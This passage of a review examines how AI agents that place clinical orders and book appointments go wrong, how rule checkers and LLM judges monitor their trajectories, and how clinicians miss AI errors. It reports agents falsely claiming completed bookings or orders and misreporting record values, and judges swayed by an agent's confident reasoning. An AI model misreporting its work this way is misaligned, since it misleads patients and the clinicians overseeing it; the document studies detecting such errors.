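MedGuard also had side effects. With Llama 3.1 8B, the number of runs that left a forbidden change in the record, such as a duplicate or wrong-patient order, rose from 125 to 174 out of 202 in tasks that required an action. With Qwen3.5 9B, such changes fell from 12 to zero in a different set of tasks, but successful runs dropped from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the agent apparently kept repeating an invalid request until it ran out of chances to place the order.

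### Agents that book appointments

Scheduling agents have a narrower job, and their developers report better results. Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, tested CareConnect, an agent that books, changes and cancels appointments and is not allowed to give medical advice. It completed 91.8% of 680 test scenarios and followed the rules 96.0% of the time on the scenarios designed to test safety. In some of the incomplete scenarios, the agent may have failed to book anything rather than made a wrong booking.

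The closest thing to an error rate from live use is a measure of how often an agent falsely reports completing a task. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives the developer's own figures for Polaris, an AI agent that talks with patients. In thousands of audited scheduling interactions, Polaris told patients that it had booked an appointment when it had not in 0.49% of cases. Software that compares the conversation with the scheduling system corrected most of these errors immediately. A later check caught the remaining 0.13% within minutes, so that staff could call the patient back.

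At those rates, a service that handles 10,000 scheduling conversations a month would give 49 patients a false confirmation, and staff would need to call 13 of them. Without the checks, some of the 49 would probably learn of the mistake only when they arrived. The rate does not include real appointments booked for the wrong day, clinic or patient.

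## Which software checks catch a wrong order?

Hospital software already checks orders, but it was designed to catch human mistakes, mainly dangerous prescriptions and orders entered for the wrong patient. Checks designed for AI agents are newer. In a November 2026 experiment, fixed rules combined with language models caught 97% of the errors a researcher had planted in agents' work. Real errors are much rarer, so most of such a system's warnings in a hospital would probably be false alarms.

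What a check can catch depends on what it compares.

| Check | What it compares | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order alert | The order with safety rules and the patient's record | A harmless test that nobody asked for |
| Identity prompt | The open record with the patient the clinician has in mind | The wrong procedure for the right patient |
| Rule-based checker | The order and the agent's steps with fixed conditions | A valid code for the wrong test |
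| Provenance link | The order with the passage it came from | A passage that is out of date |
| LLM judge | The output with the task and any evidence supplied | A referral that is missing |

### Order alerts

An order alert is a message that the EHR shows when an order breaks one of its rules, such as an order for penicillin when the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy. The rules for medicines usually come from a commercial drug database, and each hospital chooses which alerts to switch on. The evidence below is about prescriptions because the main American test of order alerts covers only those.

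The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, explains how that test works in its *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025). Hospital staff enter 9 to 13 invented patients into their own software. A prescriber then signs a set of test medication orders and writes down any warning that appears. The score is the share of unsafe orders that trigger a correct warning, and the pass mark is 60%, according to Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2024).

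Scores have risen slowly. Hospital software caught 53.9% of the errors in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent scores at about 75%, so roughly one unsafe order in four still goes through without the right warning. The weak spots include drugs that would harm a fetus and doses that need adjusting for poor kidney function.

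Much of the shortfall seems to come from how hospitals set up their software. Co and colleagues ran the test on Medi-Span, a widely used drug database, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that used the same database averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of EHR explained only about 0.1% of the variation. (Two of the five researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span.)

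Hospitals have a good reason to switch alerts off, because clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, and the center redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the few alerts that matter.

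A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, though. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that they may be overriding a duplicate message or a known exception. More specific alerts are also overridden less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. The rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, which suggests that some clinicians were using what they knew about the patient.

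Order alerts would catch an AI-drafted order that breaks one of their rules. They offer little protection against an order for an MRI of the wrong knee, because scanning either knee is safe. A hospital could write a rule that compares the side on the form with the side in the typed reason, but the rule would miss an error that the assistant made in both.

Alerts also depend on an accurate record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that used diagnoses from the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. If an AI tool added a false diagnosis to that list, as one did to the London patient's record, an alert could appear for a disease the patient never had.

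### Patient-identity prompts

Identity prompts ask clinicians to confirm whose record they have open. Unlike most order alerts, they apply to scans and blood tests as well as medicines. Researchers have tested them in a large randomized trial.

To run such a trial, researchers need to count wrong-patient orders, most of which nobody reports. They search the EHR's logs for a pattern called retract-and-reorder, in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it, then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten. For example, a doctor who orders a chest X-ray for one patient at 10:00, cancels it at 10:04, and orders the same X-ray for another patient at 10:06 probably had the wrong record open at first.

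Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked the measure in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* by contacting clinicians soon after such events. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested that an average hospital had about nine such orders a year.

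Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions:

- The first group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. This reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%.
- The second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. This reduced the odds by 40%.
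- The third group ordered as usual.

Typing probably worked better because a clinician can click a button without reading it. The causes of the errors fit this explanation. In the interviews, about 81% of wrong-patient orders followed an interruption, and only 11% came from clicking the name next to the right one (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). A clinician who returns to the wrong record after a phone call needs a reason to look at the name again.

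Five New York emergency departments introduced a prompt with a compulsory 2.5-second delay, and wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The reduction was 30% at first and 25% two years later, according to The Hospitalist. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments may have contributed. NEJM Journal Watch reports that preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, which works out at roughly three seconds per order. Diagnostic procedures made up 41% of the canceled orders and medicines 21%, so this evidence is among the most relevant to tests and scans. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35% fall in an eight-week project that used re-entry.

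A photograph of the patient at the top of the record may help prevent wrong-patient orders without interrupting anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* found significantly fewer of these orders among patients with photographs, across 2.56 million orders. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of them in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with and without them may have differed in other ways.

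Spector and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, in which limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time did not reduce wrong-patient orders. US federal guidance had recommended this limit.

An identity prompt works only if it is answered by a person who knows which patient the order is for, because an agent could copy the details from the wrong record.

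The standard retract-and-reorder measure could also miss an agent's orders entirely, because Spector and colleagues exclude orders that computers generate. It counts only errors that a clinician notices and quickly corrects.

Counting orders that clinicians cancel and soon re-enter could still be useful for AI-drafted orders that clinicians sign. Spector and colleagues describe versions that count re-entries for the same patient with a different test or one changed detail. In 2018, clinicians at their health system placed 15.9 million non-medication orders. They canceled 126,794 of these within 30 minutes, then re-entered 26,577 with a detail changed and 5,773 for another patient. A hospital could compare these rates for AI-drafted and hand-entered orders. A lower rate for AI drafts would be hard to interpret, because the drafts might contain fewer errors or clinicians might notice fewer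 of them.

### Rules and LLM judges

Agents leave a detailed log of their work, called a trajectory, which software can inspect before an order takes effect. A rule-based checker is ordinary code that tests the order and the steps that led to it against fixed conditions. An LLM judge is a language model that checks the trajectory for errors.

Neda Ghafouri compared the two in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, published in November 2026. She started with 193 correct trajectories for tasks from MedAgentBench and 15 similar tasks she added. Agents produced 137 of the trajectories, and she scripted the other 56. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as another patient's record number or a deleted laboratory check. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the faulty and correct versions separately.

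The detection rate alone is a poor measure of a judge, because a judge that flags every trajectory would catch every error. Ghafouri therefore used paired discrimination, which is calculated for each type of error as the share of faulty trajectories the judge flags minus the share of their correct twins it flags. A judge that flags 80 of 100 faulty trajectories and 30 of their 100 correct twins scores 0.50. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

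The judges' scores depended heavily on what they could read.

| What the judge received | Score when the error left the final answer unchanged | Score when the error changed the final answer | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

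These figures come from judges that were instructed to examine each step. When given only the final answer, the judges could not tell faulty work from correct work, yet they flagged more than half of the correct trajectories. Part of this failure was unavoidable, because if an agent skips a laboratory check but still gives the same answer, a judge given only that answer cannot detect the omission.

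Giving judges the record's responses helped most with misreported values, such as a potassium level that differs from the one in the record. Without them, a judge has nothing to compare the number with. Adding the agent's reasoning made these errors harder to catch and lowered the score by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation made the judges more likely to accept a wrong value. A hospital that uses a judge should give it the record's responses, and may do better to leave out the agent's explanation.

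### Which errors each check caught

Ghafouri also ran MedAgentBench's own grader, which compares an agent's work with reference answers. A hospital could not use this grader on real orders because nobody would have written the correct answers in advance. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each method caught, with judges reading the full trajectory.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of six judges |
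|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Record value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| False completion | 60 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
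| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 91 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The checker and the judges complement each other. The checker caught every false completion, since software can easily confirm whether an agent submitted the order it reported. But it missed every wrong code, because each was a real code and broke none of its rules. A majority of the judges caught all of the wrong codes, probably because they could compare each code with the written task.

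Together, the checker and a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The errors that got past both must have been misreported values, because for each of the other seven types, one of the two methods caught every error. So about a fifth of the 60 misreported values went undetected. In a hospital, an agent could justify a scan with contrast dye by citing a kidney test result that isn't in the record, and the order itself would look normal.

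Judges sometimes identified an error but passed the trajectory anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty trajectory, and nine noted that the reported value contradicted the record. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might lead judges to reject some of these trajectories.

MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, was a worse judge than the general version, scoring 0.73 for paired discrimination against 0.81. It was also the only judge to miss any of the nine tenfold overdoses, and it missed four. Using all six judges together helped little, with a score of about 0.85, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

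### The audit of unmodified runs

Planted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own, so Ghafouri also examined all 1,260 original runs by two agents. The benchmark grader had accepted 587 of them, but the checker flagged nine of these (1.5%). In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. With a different patient, skipping the lookup could have left a deficiency untreated.

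Of all runs, including those that failed the benchmark, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and reports of actions the agent had never submitted. Planted errors of these types were therefore realistic, but the experiment does not show that real errors occur in the same proportions.

The 97% figure has other limits. The judges were much smaller than the leading commercial models, which might do better. All the tasks were fairly short and came from one simulated record. Each error's potential harm was set by fixed rules without clinician review, and only 12 errors were in the most serious category. None of the eight error types involved the wrong side of the body.

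The study also could not measure the checker's false alarms. Ghafouri included a correct trajectory only if it had passed the checker, so the false-alarm rate on those trajectories was zero by design. In a hospital, a rule that requires a recent laboratory result might block a correct order because the patient had the test elsewhere.

### Why most warnings would be false

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in the study, caught 85% of faulty trajectories and flagged 3% of correct ones. Those figures sound good, but correct orders greatly outnumber faulty ones. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders and 1% of them are faulty:

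- The judge flags 85% of the 10 faulty orders, or 8.5 on average.
- It also flags 3% of the 990 correct orders, or 29.7.
- Only 8.5 of the 38.2 warnings, or 22%, concern a real error.

Ghafouri reports that 25% of warnings would be real in the same situation. The difference is probably due to rounding. If the judge had flagged five of the 193 correct trajectories, its false-alarm rate would have been 2.6%, which gives 25%. If 5% of orders are faulty, the share of real warnings rises to 63%, so a judge is most useful for an agent that makes many mistakes.

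A more sensitive judge can be less useful. The model gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the errors but flagged 14% of correct trajectories. In the same 1,000 orders, it would catch about one more error than Gemma, but it would also raise 139 false alarms, so only about 6% of its warnings would point to real errors.

False alarms are the greatest problem when errors are rare. Suppose an agent confused patients as often as the clinicians in Adelman's study did, 58 times in 100,000 orders, and made no other mistakes. A judge that caught all 58 errors but wrongly flagged 3% of the correct orders would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its warnings would be real.

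A warning that is right one time in four may still be worthwhile if checking it takes seconds and the error could lead to a mistaken operation. But staff who have learned to dismiss drug alerts would probably learn to dismiss these warnings too.

### Links to the source

Provenance links connect a warning or an order to its source, which makes it quicker to check. For a CT order, the link might lead to the transcript line where the doctor asked for the scan. Software can confirm that the line exists and mentions a CT, which would expose an order with no basis in the conversation.

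A link shows which passage an order came from, but that passage may not support the order. If a doctor only mentioned a drug as a possibility, an order for it can link to a genuine sentence and still be wrong. The links may also be inaccurate, as they sometimes were in the MEDIQA-OE competition.

Duke University's health system has tested citations together with an LLM judge, but in a tool that answers questions about patient records and doesn't place orders. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes the tool, which attaches a citation to each claim it makes. The judge, GPT-4.1, split the tool's answers into separate claims and compared each one with the patient's record.

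People checked all of the judge's verdicts for five patients. The judge had passed 170 of 187 claims, all correctly. It had flagged the other 17 as errors, but the record supported 11 of them. In several cases, Scout had cited the right passage and the judge had failed to find it. Two of the remaining six claims were also true but lacked a proper citation, so four of the 17 flagged claims were real errors.

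Most of the judge's warnings were false, even though it caught every unsupported claim in this small sample and wrongly flagged only about 6% of the supported ones. This happened because few of the claims were unsupported. The links would have helped a reviewer dismiss some of the false warnings quickly.

The reviewers found some related content in the record for every claim. The real errors included outdated information that a newer document contradicted. To catch such an error in an order, a check has to search for later entries as well as follow the link.

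### Missing orders

An order that the assistant failed to draft has no link to follow, and LLM judges are poor at noticing what is absent. The best evidence comes from visit notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. They removed a fact that the consultation had established in some pairs and added or altered something in others.

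They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the correct version of the same note, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.50 on this scale, unlike on Ghafouri's. Eight versions of a judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

A clinic would have only one note to check, without a clean version to compare it with. When tested on single notes, the version of the judge that did best on the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of perfect notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times did not make it a usable detector.

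The software did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, since a judge can search for a named fact much more easily than it can decide whether anything is missing. This method caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. A cheaper version that did both steps in a single request caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most omissions.

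This may explain why Ghafouri's judges did much better with missing actions, catching 80% of false completions. Each of her tasks stated what the agent had to do, so the judge had something specific to look for. A recorded consultation doesn't come with a list of required actions, so the equivalent check for drafted orders would extract every request the doctor made and then search the drafts for each one.

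A list helps only with the errors it covers. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in AI answers to medical questions and had a language model score them against checklists, many of them written by doctors. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored about as well as the safe version, because the checklist didn't cover the dose. Clinicians judged in 80% of their reviews that a planted error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

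Checking a list of the doctor's requests against the drafted orders would likewise reveal a missing referral but not an invented one. To find both, the software would also have to look for each drafted order in the conversation.

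## Do clinicians notice when the assistant is wrong?

Clinicians often miss errors in what software proposes. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and on average missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. Experience seems to help, and in at least one study wrong AI advice did not mislead clinicians. But most of this research is about diagnoses, prescriptions and documents. Few of the studies looked at orders for tests, scans or operations, and those that came closest recorded what clinicians recommended or wrote in their notes, not the orders they signed.

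### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the case calls for. In one form, which researchers call a commission error, a clinician follows a wrong suggestion, such as by signing a drafted order for a scan of the wrong knee. The other form is an omission error, a failure to act because no suggestion came, such as forgetting a referral that the assistant didn't draft. "Omission" here refers to the clinician's mistake, although the assistant also made one by leaving out the referral.

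Relying on software is often reasonable, since a doctor who rechecked every detail of every draft would save little time. It becomes a problem when clinicians do worse with faulty output than they would alone. To test for this, researchers have to compare clinicians who get correct output, wrong output and no output. Many studies leave out at least one of these groups.

### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

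The experiment closest to ordering procedures includes all three, though it used prescriptions instead of procedures and alerts instead of a language model. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to enter medicines into a simulated prescribing system. Each student worked through nine patient cases. Each case had three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient.

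The alert software worked properly in three of the cases and was switched off in another three. In the remaining three, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the built-in drug reference.

| Alerts | Unsafe prescription missed | Safe medicine withheld |
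|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal, but students with wrong alerts did much worse than students with none. (The paper also reports that wrong alerts increased errors by 86.6%. That figure compares total error counts, including typing mistakes that had nothing to do with the alerts, so it is not an error rate.)

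The middle column is relevant to missing orders. The students saw no message saying that the unsafe medicine was safe, but they had reason to expect a warning if a medicine was unsafe. A doctor whose assistant usually drafts every order from a visit may similarly assume that today's list is complete.

The false alarms may have contributed to this result. Each case with wrong alerts contained both a false alarm and a missing warning, so a student who had dealt with the false alarm may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

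Imperfect alerts could still be better than none, so a high miss rate when alerts are wrong isn't enough reason for a hospital to switch them off. If the students had missed 8.3% of unsafe prescriptions when the alerts worked and 77.8% when they failed, the alerts could have failed in up to 59% of cases before the students missed more than they did unaided. This calculation ignores the harm from false alarms and assumes that students would keep trusting alerts that failed so often.

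*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), by the same team, used the system's logs to examine how the students checked their prescriptions. Students who used the drug reference spent 34% of their time in it when alerts were off, 26.6% when alerts were wrong and 18.2% when alerts were correct. They were more likely to miss an error if they hadn't opened the page about the medicine concerned.

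Even among students who opened the page they needed, 46% missed the error when the alerts were wrong, compared with 35% when the alerts were off. Earlier research in aviation and process control found the same pattern, which the paper calls "looking-but-not-seeing." Links from a drafted order to the transcript may have the same weakness. A doctor can click on the link, see that the conversation was about a knee, and not notice which knee.

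Another analysis of the same experiment found that the students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them, which suggests that they were checking less rather than overwhelmed. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines didn't change how much the students relied on the alerts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Adelman and colleagues' finding that most wrong-patient orders followed an interruption. In Lyell's simulation, the half-finished order stayed on the screen, so students could easily pick up where they had left off, and there was no second patient's record to open by mistake.

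The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and no real patient was at risk. Lyell and colleagues caution that the size of the effect in a working clinic will depend on the users, the task and the accuracy of the software.

### Radiologists and false findings

Experienced doctors can be misled too. Before language models were common in clinics, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

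| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right. The most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestions were wrong, but was still wrong in more than half of those cases.

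The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the study can't show how they would have done without one. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, part of the gap would have appeared without any AI.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided this problem by having each radiologist read the same scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to a decision about procedures, but it tested image-analysis software rather than a language model.

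Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. The AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm on ten of the scans. For each suspected aneurysm, the radiologists recommended no follow-up, another MRI, or an invasive X-ray examination of the blood vessels called a catheter angiogram.

The three inexperienced radiologists made 30 judgements about the false findings. They recommended an MRI in nine of them without AI and in 21 with it. The three very experienced radiologists recommended an MRI in eight without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recommendations for catheter angiograms hardly changed in any group. In a hospital, the inexperienced radiologists' 12 additional MRI recommendations could have led to unnecessary scans.

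The AI also helped the inexperienced radiologists. With it, they found all of the real aneurysms instead of 69%, and they took about a minute less per scan. A department could reasonably accept some unnecessary MRIs in return for fewer missed aneurysms.

Afterwards, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the AI, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. Clinicians can therefore notice that a suggestion is probably wrong and order the scan anyway. Suggestions to do more may be particularly hard to refuse because an extra scan seems safe and a missed aneurysm can be fatal. The same reasoning could lead clinicians to accept an unnecessary test proposed by an assistant.

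These findings don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 participants, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Their screen-reading workload also fell by 44%. The AI in a screening program is right far more often than the suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were. Experiments with many planted errors measure how much damage each error does, but the overall effect also depends on how often errors occur.

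### Physicians with flawed advice from ChatGPT

The main language-model trial tested whether training protects doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that taught them how to evaluate a model's output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

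The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps.

Physicians who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

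Only three of the six recommendations were wrong. If the scores average all six cases and the whole loss came from those three, the loss averaged about 28 points per wrong recommendation. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The score for next steps is the most relevant part for orders, since a doctor with the wrong diagnosis in mind will often request the wrong test. But the published summary combines it with the other parts, so it doesn't show how many inappropriate tests the physicians proposed.

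Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that the trial demonstrates automation bias. They argue that it shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than a bias towards machines, and that a mistaken opinion from a colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much.

The trial can't show whether physicians accepted bad advice because it came from a machine, since both groups knew that ChatGPT had written it. Testing this would require another group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believes a human colleague wrote them. If those physicians also scored about 73%, the errors themselves would explain the lower score. If they scored closer to 85%, the physicians in the trial were accepting the bad advice because it came from a machine.

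The trial had no group of physicians working without recommendations, so it cannot show whether a flawed assistant is worse than none. The comparison group had good advice, and part of the 14-point gap may be the benefit of that advice. If physicians working alone would also have scored 73%, the errors cancelled out the assistant's benefit but did no further harm.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to Lyell's experiment, which had an unaided group and found that wrong alerts were clearly worse than no alerts. The students also missed more unsafe prescriptions when the software gave no warning, so false statements about those medicines can't have been the cause. But the experiment didn't compare the software with a human checker either. Students who expected a pharmacist to check their work might have relaxed in the same way.

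Why a doctor accepted a wrong order matters to a hospital trying to prevent the next one. If doctors accept plausible errors from any source, a label that says "drafted by AI" may not help much. The 20-hour course didn't fully protect the physicians in this trial, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests another approach.

### Reviewing drafts

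The physicians in Qazi's study asked for advice and then wrote their own answers, whereas a doctor with a drafting assistant reads a finished text and decides whether to change it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and asked them to edit each reply before sending it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

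In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four that contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

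Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 left the error in, so at least four must have edited each draft and still missed the mistake. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a physician who edited a draft also caught its errors.

The blood clot and ketoacidosis errors are most like a missing order, because in both cases the draft should have prompted urgent care and didn't. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error, even though Medical Economics describes the signs as textbook. The reply would have been sensible for a stomach virus, so a physician who read only the reply would have found little to object to.

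The study was small, and no physicians wrote replies without AI. Some of them might have missed the clot even without a draft, so the figures don't show how many of the missed errors were due to the drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, better assistants could make each remaining error harder to catch. Lyell and colleagues raise the same concern about accurate alerts. Fewer errors would still reach patients if accuracy improved faster than vigilance declined.

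*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to have their discharge papers prepared in the usual way or drafted by a language model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those 58 drafts before signing.

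The clinicians caught unsupported statements more often than incorrectly expanded abbreviations. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the record, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly. Wrong expansions therefore made up 16 of the 20 errors that remained after the review.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few errors, and if one abbreviation appeared in several drafts, a single misunderstanding could account for several misses. But the difference is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. A doctor can recognize an unsupported addition because it doesn't match anything they remember about the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it is a real medical term in a place where the doctor expects one.

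Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the errors that remained, but not conclusive. Even if 5% of AI-drafted records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would have about a one in 20 chance of including none.

### When wrong advice did not mislead clinicians

Some clinicians are good at resisting wrong advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study in which primary care clinicians and people without medical training assessed images of skin conditions with help from AI. The clinicians listed possible diagnoses, while the non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or an explanation written by a language model.

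The non-experts tended to accept the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong. Incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the clinicians, who did best with the prediction alone. Orson Xu, who led the study, said that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and compares the AI's answer with it, whereas a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

People deferred to the AI more if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis, which supports the interpretation above. The radiologists in the aneurysm study had to look at the AI's findings first, which may partly explain why the inexperienced ones followed them so often. But the two groups in the skin study had different tasks, so expertise may not explain all of the difference between them.

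Doctors can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Lyell's students also relied too little on correct warnings, overriding them with comments such as "patient usual dose."

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in two hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial had 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, and the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves than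 for those who hadn't used it.

Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that the specialists were copying the chatbot. They trained software to tell from a patient's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than guessing. They also compared the two groups' notes on five points, including which tests the specialists ordered, and found no significant differences. They conclude that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

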